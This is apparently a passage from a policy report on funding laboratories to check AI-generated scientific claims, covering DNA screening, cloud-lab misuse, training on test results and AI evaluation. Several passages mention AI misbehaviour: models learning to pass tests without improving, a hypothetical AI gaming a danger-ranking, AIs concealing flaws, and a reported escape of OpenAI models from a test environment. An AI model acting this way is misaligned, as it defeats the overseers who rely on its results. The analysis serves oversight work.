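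The rules for DNA are stricter. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. Grantees who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt.

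A cloud laboratory gets some protection from this, since many biology experiments start with an order for DNA. However, the duties NTI describes apply to people who sell or buy DNA. Under the 2024 framework, a cloud laboratory that did not sell DNA counted as a customer, so it did not have a seller's duty to vet its own customers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill before the US Senate, would cover DNA sellers no matter who pays for the order, and companies could face damages of up to $750,000. As introduced, the bill doesn't mention cloud laboratories.

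RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* reports that even screening of DNA orders is mostly voluntary and uneven in Europe. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's biosafety rules to all biohazards and strengthening the committees that enforce them at each institution. These changes could bring some automated university laboratories under the rules. Public funders can act without new laws by making customer checks and protocol review a condition of their grants. NSF's nodes still have time to set up both before they must take outside users.

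### Safer designs for testing

A laboratory that only tests is less useful to a malicious customer than one that also optimizes. In a test-only laboratory, the customer sends a finished candidate and a written claim, staff choose the measurements, and the customer learns whether the claim held up. In a closed-loop laboratory, each result is used to improve the next design, so a customer can turn a poor design into a good one. A test-only laboratory also has to limit how many variants of one candidate a customer may send, or the customer could use the results to do the optimizing themselves. It can still use adaptive measurement. PNNL's microscope system, for example, selects where on an alloy sample to look next but doesn't change the alloy.

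This design leaves the laboratory almost as open, since it can still publish its results and accept candidates from anyone. But the laboratory would be less useful. For example, staff could tell a group that its battery material breaks down after 50 charges but couldn't help fix it.

Restricting access to known institutions has a greater drawback because it would exclude independent scientists, new companies and researchers in countries with few recognized universities. Many of them need a shared laboratory because they have none of their own, and some may also be the most willing to challenge an AI company's claim. Letting an established scientist vouch for an outsider would reduce this problem. The drawback of protocol review is that applicants must show unpublished ideas to strangers. The Copenhagen team's dispute with Anthropic suggests that suspicion can arise quickly when two groups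 reach the same finding.

The hardest decision about adversarial experiments is what to publish, because a team that looks for ways a candidate could hurt people will sometimes find one. A full report would warn buyers, but it would also show anyone who wanted to cause that harm how to do it. The laboratory could announce the failure at once and give the details only to the developer, regulators and a few vetted reviewers. Other scientists would then have to trust the verdict without checking it, whereas outsiders found the A-Lab's errors by using published data. Losing that outside scrutiny is justified for a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but rarely for a material such as a magnet.

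The misuse objection is weak for most materials testing but serious for biology, where a laboratory should not open to remote customers until it can screen both the customers and their experiments.

### How test results become training data

NSF expects its laboratories to improve AI as well as science. It says experiments in the network "will in turn inform advances in AI systems", and mentions better automated laboratories as one benefit. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the agency's technology directorate, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which experimental data drive the next set of hypotheses.

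Private companies are building laboratories around the same cycle. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences has raised about $500 million for robotic "AI science factories" and that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round for closed-loop work on materials.

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 molecules and a laboratory finds that 50 of them work. The developer now has 1,000 proposals paired with their outcomes, including 950 failures of the kind that journals seldom publish. The simplest way to use these results is to show them to the AI before asking for the next batch, as in the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo. This doesn't change the model itself, so a user who starts without the results gets no benefit from them.

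The developer can also retrain the model on the test results, either by teaching it to predict outcomes or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for proposals that pass. The retrained model should make better proposals from the start. The laboratory then tests those proposals, and the results become the next round of training data.

Fast feedback of this kind is scarce in the physical sciences. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues observe that the strongest claims of autonomous discovery come from mathematics and computing, where a machine can check the answer. A quick, reliable laboratory would bring chemistry and biology closer to having such a check. A funder that pays for a higher κ, the measure of how decisive a test is, also pays for better training data, because the qualities that make a test decisive also make its results useful for training. *Semantic Representation for Agentic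 Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes VERID, which separates laboratory noise from small biological signals, and calls that separation the main physical prerequisite for agents to learn from experiments at scale.

Training a model on test results can also make the test unreliable, because the model may learn to pass it without producing better candidates. Another hazard is overlap between training data and test cases, which has already occurred at the A-Lab. A published correction removed one of the laboratory's compounds because it was in the training data, and explained that the others were new to the prediction platform rather than to science.

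### One field or general capability

A model trained on data from Ginkgo's plates might learn which ingredients help bacterial extract make more protein. That would speed up both beneficial and harmful work in one area of biology, but it would not help the model write software or plan a business. The model's general capability would improve only if it learned skills that apply in other fields, such as choosing a good control, noticing a faulty instrument or abandoning a bad idea.

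There is some evidence that such habits transfer. Faraday, the model that Falck and colleagues trained to replicate papers, also did well in scientific fields outside its training. But it only replicated computer experiments, so the result is weak evidence about skills outside research. There is less evidence about physical laboratories. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded companies, including Lila and Periodic, had released little peer-reviewed validation.

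Laboratories are also a slow source of training feedback for AI. The Ginkgo project took six months to make its measurements, and a computer can check that many short programs in a day. For now, a laboratory that tests drugs or alloys probably adds little to general AI capability, although it could make a specialized model much better at its task.

Tests of some materials could indirectly help AI. If a laboratory confirmed one of the insulators that Discovered Materials is looking for, chipmakers could use it to make more powerful chips for AI. That would take years, and the chips would also have many other uses.

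Checking machine learning research adds to the risk more directly. A service that tests new training methods shows developers which ones work, and agents that learn to do this checking are learning part of how to build their successors. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* lists this kind of recursive self-improvement among the safety problems of autonomous science. A funder worried about the pace of AI should therefore be much more careful with a programme that verifies machine learning results than with one that buys X-ray instruments.

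### Limiting what developers can learn

A laboratory can reduce the training signal by returning only a pass or fail verdict. If 5% of candidates pass, each verdict carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, so 200 verdicts carry less than 60 bits. Raw instrument data from a single sample can run to millions of bits, although most of them are useless for training a model. Returning only verdicts slows learning but does not prevent it, because a few hundred well-chosen verdicts could still help to tune a specialized model. Withholding the raw data also has a serious drawback, because scientists need it to understand a failure and outsiders need it to catch a mistaken verdict.

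Delaying publication by, say, a year would make other developers wait for the laboratory's data, but the developer that submitted the candidates would already have its own results. The delay would mostly protect that developer's lead. It would also work against the faster publication that the Astera Institute is paying for. A contract could instead forbid developers to train on the results. Readers would still have access to the data, but a breach would be hard to detect.

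Keeping a small share of tests secret for a limited time makes more sense. The laboratory would choose these tests itself and withhold the results from every developer until the model under test was final, much as the CASP contest does with protein structures. Everything else could stay open. This would do little to slow AI progress, but it would preserve some tests that no model had trained on. For high-stakes decisions, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues similarly recommend checking an agent's conclusions against measurements it does not control.

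### Whether cheaper tests shorten the queue

People often use more of something when it gets cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. If tests cost half as much, it becomes worthwhile to submit candidates that nobody would have bothered to test before. The table shows the laboratories from the earlier example, which could do 200 units of checking a month, with the cost of each check halved.

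| | Claims arriving | Checked | Unchecked | Λ (verification pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 5 |
| Half the cost, no rebound | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 2.5 |
| Half the cost, 20% more claims | 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 3 |
| Half the cost, twice the claims | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 5 |

If claims rise by only 20%, the number left unchecked returns to 800, even though verification pressure is well below its old level. If claims double, the pressure returns to 5 and twice as many go unchecked as before the expansion. The laboratories still deliver twice as many answers in every case, so the money still has value after a rebound, but it would be unwise to promise a shorter queue.

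Earlier automation suggests that rebounds can be large. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Scientists responded by reading far more DNA, and databases filled with genes that nobody had studied in the lab. Claude's search for new enzyme systems depended on having so many of these genes to search. The bottleneck moved from sequencing genes to finding out what they do.

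Drug companies had a similar experience with robots that screen compounds. By the 1990s, these robots could test tens of thousands of compounds a day, and companies built up collections of a million or more to supply them. Yet Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Stricter regulation and the difficulty of improving on existing drugs explain part of the decline. Faster screening did not reverse it, and promising compounds still had to go through clinical trials.

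Neither case gives a rebound rate for AI-generated candidates. The effect could be smaller for AI, because generators already produce far more candidates than anyone could test, and cheaper tests would hardly change that. But cheaper tests could change how many of those candidates people send to a laboratory. A fee for each test would discourage careless submissions, though it would favor rich companies over university groups. A quota for each submitter treats companies and university groups more equally, but it can delay a group that has many good candidates. Giving each group some free tests and charging for the rest would keep the laboratory open to groups with little money.

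The extra requests would also reach the people who review experiments for safety. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that the committees overseeing research on people and animals may receive many more proposals from AI. If a laboratory doubles its output without adding biosecurity reviewers, each request gets half as much attention. Budgets for new testing capacity should therefore include money for more reviewers.

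## Whether checking capacity is a good differential-development bet

The money for a testing laboratory could instead go to enforcing limits on AI or to evaluating the AI systems themselves. One standard for comparing these uses is differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought it was nearly impossible to make a ban on a profitable technology fully effective, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, diagnostics and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

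Bostrom also noted that a development that helps attackers and defenders equally is generally neutral for security, though it may do good in other ways. Many testing laboratories could be neutral for security. A laboratory that speeds up all of biology equally may be worth funding as science, but it would not count as a safety measure.

### Later versions of the idea

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as changing the relative timing of technologies to reduce a specific risk. Their example is low-emission energy, which limits climate change by replacing fossil fuels sooner. They distinguish among safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people without changing the dangerous technology; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk. Independent testing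 is mostly a safety technology, since its results let people fix or reject a flawed candidate.

The approach only works if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its arrival time. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea but keeps both conditions.

*d/acc* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defense easier without giving more control to a central authority, since that authority can itself be the source of the danger. For testing, this favors many laboratories with open results over one official center, and NIH's advisers objected to its replication centers partly on those grounds. But open access also helps malicious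 customers, so decentralizing a laboratory can make it less defensive.

### Telling protection from danger

Critics doubt that anyone can sort technologies this way in advance. Nielsen gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree. A shield against nuclear missiles may make the country that has it more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. In his own 2002 list, Bostrom recommended promoting superintelligence and surveillance, which many people now see as dangers.

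*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that whether an AI system favors attack or defense depends mainly on how people develop, deploy and control it, and that the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. The same is true of laboratory robots, which could check a vaccine or improve a toxin. The objection therefore means that cloud laboratories cannot be called protective as a class. It is weaker against a particular laboratory with rules on who may use it and for what, because a funder can judge the rules along with the machines.

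Nielsen still finds the idea useful but wants independent evaluators with different backgrounds to reassess each line of work regularly. A funder could do this by reviewing a laboratory's customers and results every year and moving its money if most of the work was ordinary discovery. Nielsen was at the Astera Institute, which is now helping to fund NSF's cloud laboratories, but the notes do not promote them.

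The notes also suggest where public money is most needed. Markets supply safety well when the customer suffers immediately and everyone can see why. After early crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other makers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do badly when harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on other people. Buyers of an AI-designed battery will notice if it doesn't hold a charge, so its maker has good reason to test that. But it may take years for anyone to notice that waste from the factory is poisoning a river, so public testing should concentrate on harms of that sort.

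### Whether faster science favors defenders

Supporters of more laboratories can argue that speed itself favors protection. In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organizations use the newest science for protection, while small groups that might misuse science are T years behind. If science grows at a yearly rate g, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is

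(s/o)(1 + g)^T

where s and o measure how much of science is useful for protection and for attack. Faster growth widens the large organizations' lead, so the ratio rises even if most new science is offensive.

AI can shrink that lead. If it gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the ratio becomes

(s/o) / (x + (1 − x)(1 + g)^(−T))

Suppose, for illustration, that s equals o and the lag is 20 years. With 3% growth and an x of 0, the ratio is 1.8. Doubling growth to 6% raises the ratio to 3.2, but if x also rises to 0.5, the ratio is 1.5, below the original 1.8. A cloud laboratory can raise both g and x because it speeds up research and gives outsiders equipment they lack. An X-ray instrument that only facility staff operate raises g with much less effect on x.

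The ratio leaves out some dangers. Offensive capabilities still grow in absolute terms, and a favorable ratio matters little if one successful attack can kill millions. Large organizations can also do harm. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety rules.

### Four tests for a programme

To be a good safety investment, a testing programme should reduce harm more than it speeds up risky capabilities. It should also fund something nobody would otherwise build, arrive in time, and stay independent of the people whose claims it checks. The ratings below are judgements based on the programmes' designs and records, since nobody has measured how much harm they prevent.

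| | Reduces harm more than it adds risk? | Needs safety money to exist? | Arrives in time? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication centers | Probably, with high-stakes claims | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if outsiders choose the claims |
| Characterization facilities | Probably, but the benefit is modest | Only for reserved time | Yes, with existing instruments | Yes, if staff do the measuring |
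| Cloud laboratories | Doubtful in biology | Mostly no | Partly | Doubtful |
| Automated reproduction | Probably, outside machine learning | Partly | Yes | Depends on whose AI does the checking |

How soon checking capacity is needed depends on how fast AI improves. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast from METR is that AI will do more than 99% of that research by 2032. If either is roughly right, a programme that produces its first results in the 2030s could miss the years when outside checks matter most.

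Replication centers have the strongest case for safety funding because they are the least likely to exist without it. No company profits from repeating another group's experiment, and NIH dropped its plan for four centers. The centers also add little danger, since the claims they test are usually public already. An exception would be a published method for making a pathogen more harmful, because a successful replication would show attackers that it works. How much harm the centers prevent depends on which claims they test. Repeating famous psychology experiments, for example, will not protect anyone from a toxic AI-designed drug. Replication is also slow, and SCORE took seven years.

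Governments would run X-ray and neutron sources even without concerns about AI, so spending safety money on another one would mostly buy ordinary science. Spending it on reserved instrument time and on staff to measure other people's samples would buy checks that nobody pays for now. Safety money may also be needed to keep existing instruments running. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 despite that pledge. Measuring magnets and alloys carries little risk of misuse, but the benefit is also limited. For example, a diffraction pattern can expose a false claim about a crystal but can't show whether dust from the material causes cancer.

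Cloud laboratories have the weakest case as safety spending. Customers can use them to improve a dangerous design as well as to test it, and NSF and private investors are already funding them on a large scale. Safety funders would do more by paying for customer screening, protocol review and independent checks in laboratories that others are building. Ginkgo's laboratory is open to customers now, but NSF's nodes don't have to take outside users until about 2028. Some of those nodes may later depend on AI developers for income.

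Automated reproduction would be the quickest to set up, and the Replication Engine would start checking papers in its first year. A malicious user would gain little from it because its agents run no laboratory experiments. Skipping machine learning papers would lower the risk that the agents speed up AI research. Journals and AI companies have reasons to build similar tools for themselves, but less reason to publish a red badge on their own work. The main doubt is whether the checks would be independent, because a paper's authors and the agents checking it may rely on the same AI models.

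A larger proposal from IFP shows that new science funding can leave out checking. IFP wants the US government to fund 25 "X-Labs", independent research institutes that would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. Together they would cost $250 million to $1.25 billion a year. IFP makes a good case that existing grants won't pay for them. A standard NIH grant gives one investigator around $600,000 a year for a project specified in advance, which is too little for shared equipment and a large permanent team. But the proposal is about discovery and doesn't reserve any time for testing other people's claims.

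One type of X-Lab would work on a clearly defined bottleneck, and a funder could choose testing high-stakes claims as that bottleneck. At $75,000 per replication, even the smallest award would pay for about 130 a year.

### Expansion and restriction compared

Simple limits can start sooner than laboratories, which need equipment, staff and working protocols. The strictest limits, though, depend on hardware built in advance. Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. In one version, a chip in industrial AI hardware would stop the machine unless three international bodies approved its operation every week. Designing and installing those chips could take as long as building a laboratory.

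Rules are easier to reverse than buildings, but the harm from a mistake matters more than the ease of repeal. Researchers can later do the work that an unnecessary limit delayed, though some patients will have waited too long for a drug. If a laboratory misses a flaw in an engineered microbe that is then released, the release may be impossible to undo.

Expansion is easier to support politically because it gives universities and companies money instead of telling them to stop. What happened to NIH's centers suggests that this political support doesn't always extend to checking. Support for limits has also grown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 request for tools to pace AI development, according to IFP. IFP also warns that politicians may resort to cruder measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centers, if serious harm appears before anyone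 has a plan.

Taxpayers pay for public laboratories, and the amount appears in a budget. A government spends little to write a limit, but the limit does greater harm to people who would have benefited from a delayed drug or material. That harm is easy to underestimate because nobody knows which patients an undiscovered drug would have saved.

The biggest difference between building checking capacity and slowing development is how much cooperation each requires. One country can build a laboratory, publish the results and help buyers everywhere. If it limits only its own companies, they may lose ground to foreign competitors. Buterin considers slowdowns unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead, but he accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far.

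Nielsen sees more value in imperfect bans. A lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. The United States has also restricted China's access to the most advanced chipmaking machines by pressuring ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on them. Few suppliers in laboratory science are that dominant, so a similar restriction would be harder to enforce there.

### Acting only as fast as laboratories can test

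Testing and limits work well together when the limit applies to using AI-designed products. Suppose nobody may use an AI-designed product in a high-stakes class, such as engineered microbes, until an outside laboratory has tested it. Developers can still generate as many designs as they like, but the number used can't exceed the number that laboratories can test.

The earlier example had 1,000 claims a month and capacity for 200 tests. If 50 of those claims are high-stakes, the laboratories can test all 50 and have 150 tests left for the others. If high-stakes claims rise to 300 a month, 100 have to wait each month. Without the rule, people could use those 100 untested. More capacity would then shorten the wait without lowering the standard.

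Such a rule would give developers a reason to pay for laboratories, since they could not sell a product until somebody tested it. Drug companies pay for clinical trials for the same reason. But developers would also press the laboratories to be quick and lenient, so it would be better if developers paid their fees into a common fund and an independent body assigned the tests. Some developers would try to label their products low-stakes to avoid the wait for testing. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, such as an outbreak with no other treatment, so that patients could use a partly tested drug while doctors track the results.

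IFP has designed a related combination for automated AI research. Experts would set risk thresholds in advance, and crossing one would trigger incentives for companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, protecting society from AI's harms, or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP does not argue that conditions already justify this, and AI could still improve faster under it than it does today. For laboratory science, the threshold could be the number of untested high-stakes candidates in the queue. A developer that crossed it would have to pay for more testing before submitting more candidates.

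### Which candidates to test first

The order in which a laboratory tests candidates can greatly affect how many dangerous ones it finds. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 candidates, 100 of them dangerous, and the laboratory's test always recognizes a dangerous one. If the laboratory tests 1,000 candidates at random, it finds about 10 of the dangerous ones. Doubling its capacity raises that to about 20. If somebody first ranks the candidates by likely danger, and 80 of the dangerous ones land in the top 1,000, the laboratory can find those 80 with its original capacity.

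| How the laboratory chooses | Dangerous candidates found with 1,000 tests | With 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 20 |
| From those that forecasters flag, if they are right 77% of the time | 33 | 65 |
| From the top of a ranking with 80 of the 100 in its first tenth | 80 | 82 |

The second row uses the accuracy of SCORE's forecasters and assumes it is the same for dangerous and harmless candidates. The forecasters would then flag 77 dangerous candidates and 2,277 harmless ones, so a laboratory that could run 1,000 tests would check fewer than half of the flagged candidates. It would still find more dangerous ones than a laboratory that ran twice as many tests on candidates chosen at random.

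Extra capacity is very useful with this imperfect flag because the laboratory still has many flagged candidates to test. With the better ranking, another 1,000 tests find only about two additional dangerous candidates if the ranking is no help below its top tenth. A funder should therefore find out how good its ranking is before deciding how much laboratory capacity to buy.

The better ranking may be unachievable, because it would have to put 80% of the dangerous candidates in the first tenth while keeping about 91% of the harmless ones out. SCORE's forecasters judged finished studies, and forecasters would have much less information about a molecule that nobody has made. SCORE's forecasters also weren't predicting danger, so a funder would have to test a ranking on candidates whose hazards are already known.

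Ranking by stakes is easier. A reader can't tell from a proposal whether a microbe has a hidden flaw, but can see that it reproduces and that a company plans to spread it on farmland. Funders could give priority to the candidates that would do the most damage if the claims about them were false, based on how many people would be exposed and whether anyone could recall the product. They would still miss some dangerous products that look routine. Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative, and a ranking by apparent stakes might have put it well below an experimental cancer drug.

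A capable AI with aims of its own might also learn the ranking rules and make a dangerous candidate rank low. Random tests offer some protection. Suppose a similar batch of 10,000 arrives every month, and the laboratory uses 100 of its tests on random picks from the lower nine tenths. If that portion of each batch contains only 20 dangerous candidates, as in the example, those tests should find about one every six months. If it contains 80, they should find about five in the same period, which would be a sign that the ranking has failed.

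The list itself could be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which draws on work by the legal scholar Swire, compares how much knowledge helps attackers and defenders. Publishing software code tends to help defenders because programmers can find and fix its flaws, but an army gains little by publishing the locations of its land mines. A list of the 1,000 most dangerous molecules is more like those locations, so only the laboratory and a few vetted reviewers should see it. The laboratory could publish its general ranking method if it kept its random picks secret.

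### The case for expansion first

Testing laboratories are useful even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared. Two of IFP's criteria for AI policy are that a measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely, and that it should avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse. A laboratory that tests water filters and drugs meets both, and a country can build one without a treaty. The caps described earlier have not stopped submissions from rising, and anyone who expects people to get around limits should want good tests in place before many more candidates arrive.

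This argument is persuasive if the money pays for checks on claims that could hurt people. It is much weaker for laboratories that spend nearly all their time on discovery, and it depends on people having time to act on a warning.

### The case for restriction first

People who would start with limits doubt there will be enough time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology, because an engineered pathogen can spread before anyone develops a treatment. Attackers also have the advantage against critical infrastructure, because they need only one weakness while defenders have to fix them all. The paper cites the American attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles during the Cold War, which failed despite heavy spending.

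*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. By that standard, a laboratory that finds 80 of 100 dangerous candidates has failed if one of the remaining 20 starts a pandemic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and leaves open how to shift the balance toward defence.

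These arguments are strong for anything that copies itself. They do not justify similar limits on magnets, batteries or most drugs, because a missed flaw in one of these harms a limited number of people and the maker can withdraw the product. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends spreading a dual-use technology widely when it favors defenders. The arguments for restriction first therefore support strict limits on a narrow part of biology, but not on most AI-generated science.

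### The case for doing both

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence could be only a few years away, there is no time to build enough defences, so people also have to "slow down the bad". Buterin would start with legal liability for harm and prepare the emergency cut in computing power in case liability isn't enough. One version of liability would hold owners responsible if an AI took over their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give a cloud laboratory a strong reason to secure its robots.

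Combining limits on the most dangerous work with more testing capacity suits a funder who can't tell how much time is left. The limits can start early and loosen as laboratories become able to test more. The danger is that only one of the two wins political support. A rule that requires tests amounts to a ban if no laboratory can perform them, and laboratories' warnings may achieve little if nobody has to act on them.

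### Evaluating the AI instead

A funder could also pay for evaluations of the AI systems that generate the candidates. The US government funds such evaluations through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years (FedScoop). Including its share of a government loan, it had about $15 million available. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year. It recommends at least $84 million a year and had earlier proposed a staff of 184.

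About 1,120 replications at $75,000 each would cost $84 million, which is less than the average of $95 million a year that NSF has committed to its cloud laboratories.

The best argument for CAISI is that one evaluation can apply to thousands of candidates. If evaluators find that an AI conceals flaws in its work, buyers have a reason to distrust everything it has proposed. A laboratory testing one molecule at a time would take much longer to give them that reason. Evaluators also look for dangers unrelated to any scientific proposal, which testing molecules would not prevent. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

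But an AI with no hidden aims can still be wrong about whether a drug is toxic, and an evaluator can't learn how often that happens without testing some of its predictions. If CAISI spent 5% of an $84 million budget on these tests, it could afford about 56 laboratory checks a year. If a fifth of the AI's predictions were wrong, 56 random checks would usually estimate its error rate to within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a reliable generator from a poor one, but not to certify any particular drug.

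Congress has shown some interest in a stronger CAISI. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need.

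The $84 million budget is an estimate by IFP, an advocate, which also produced the $75,000 price for a replication. But even if the center needed only half that budget, its current funding would fall well short. A funder whose only aim is safety should close that gap before paying for general-purpose laboratories. Independent tests of the highest-stakes candidates deserve funding at the same time, because no evaluation of an AI can show that a particular microbe is safe to release.
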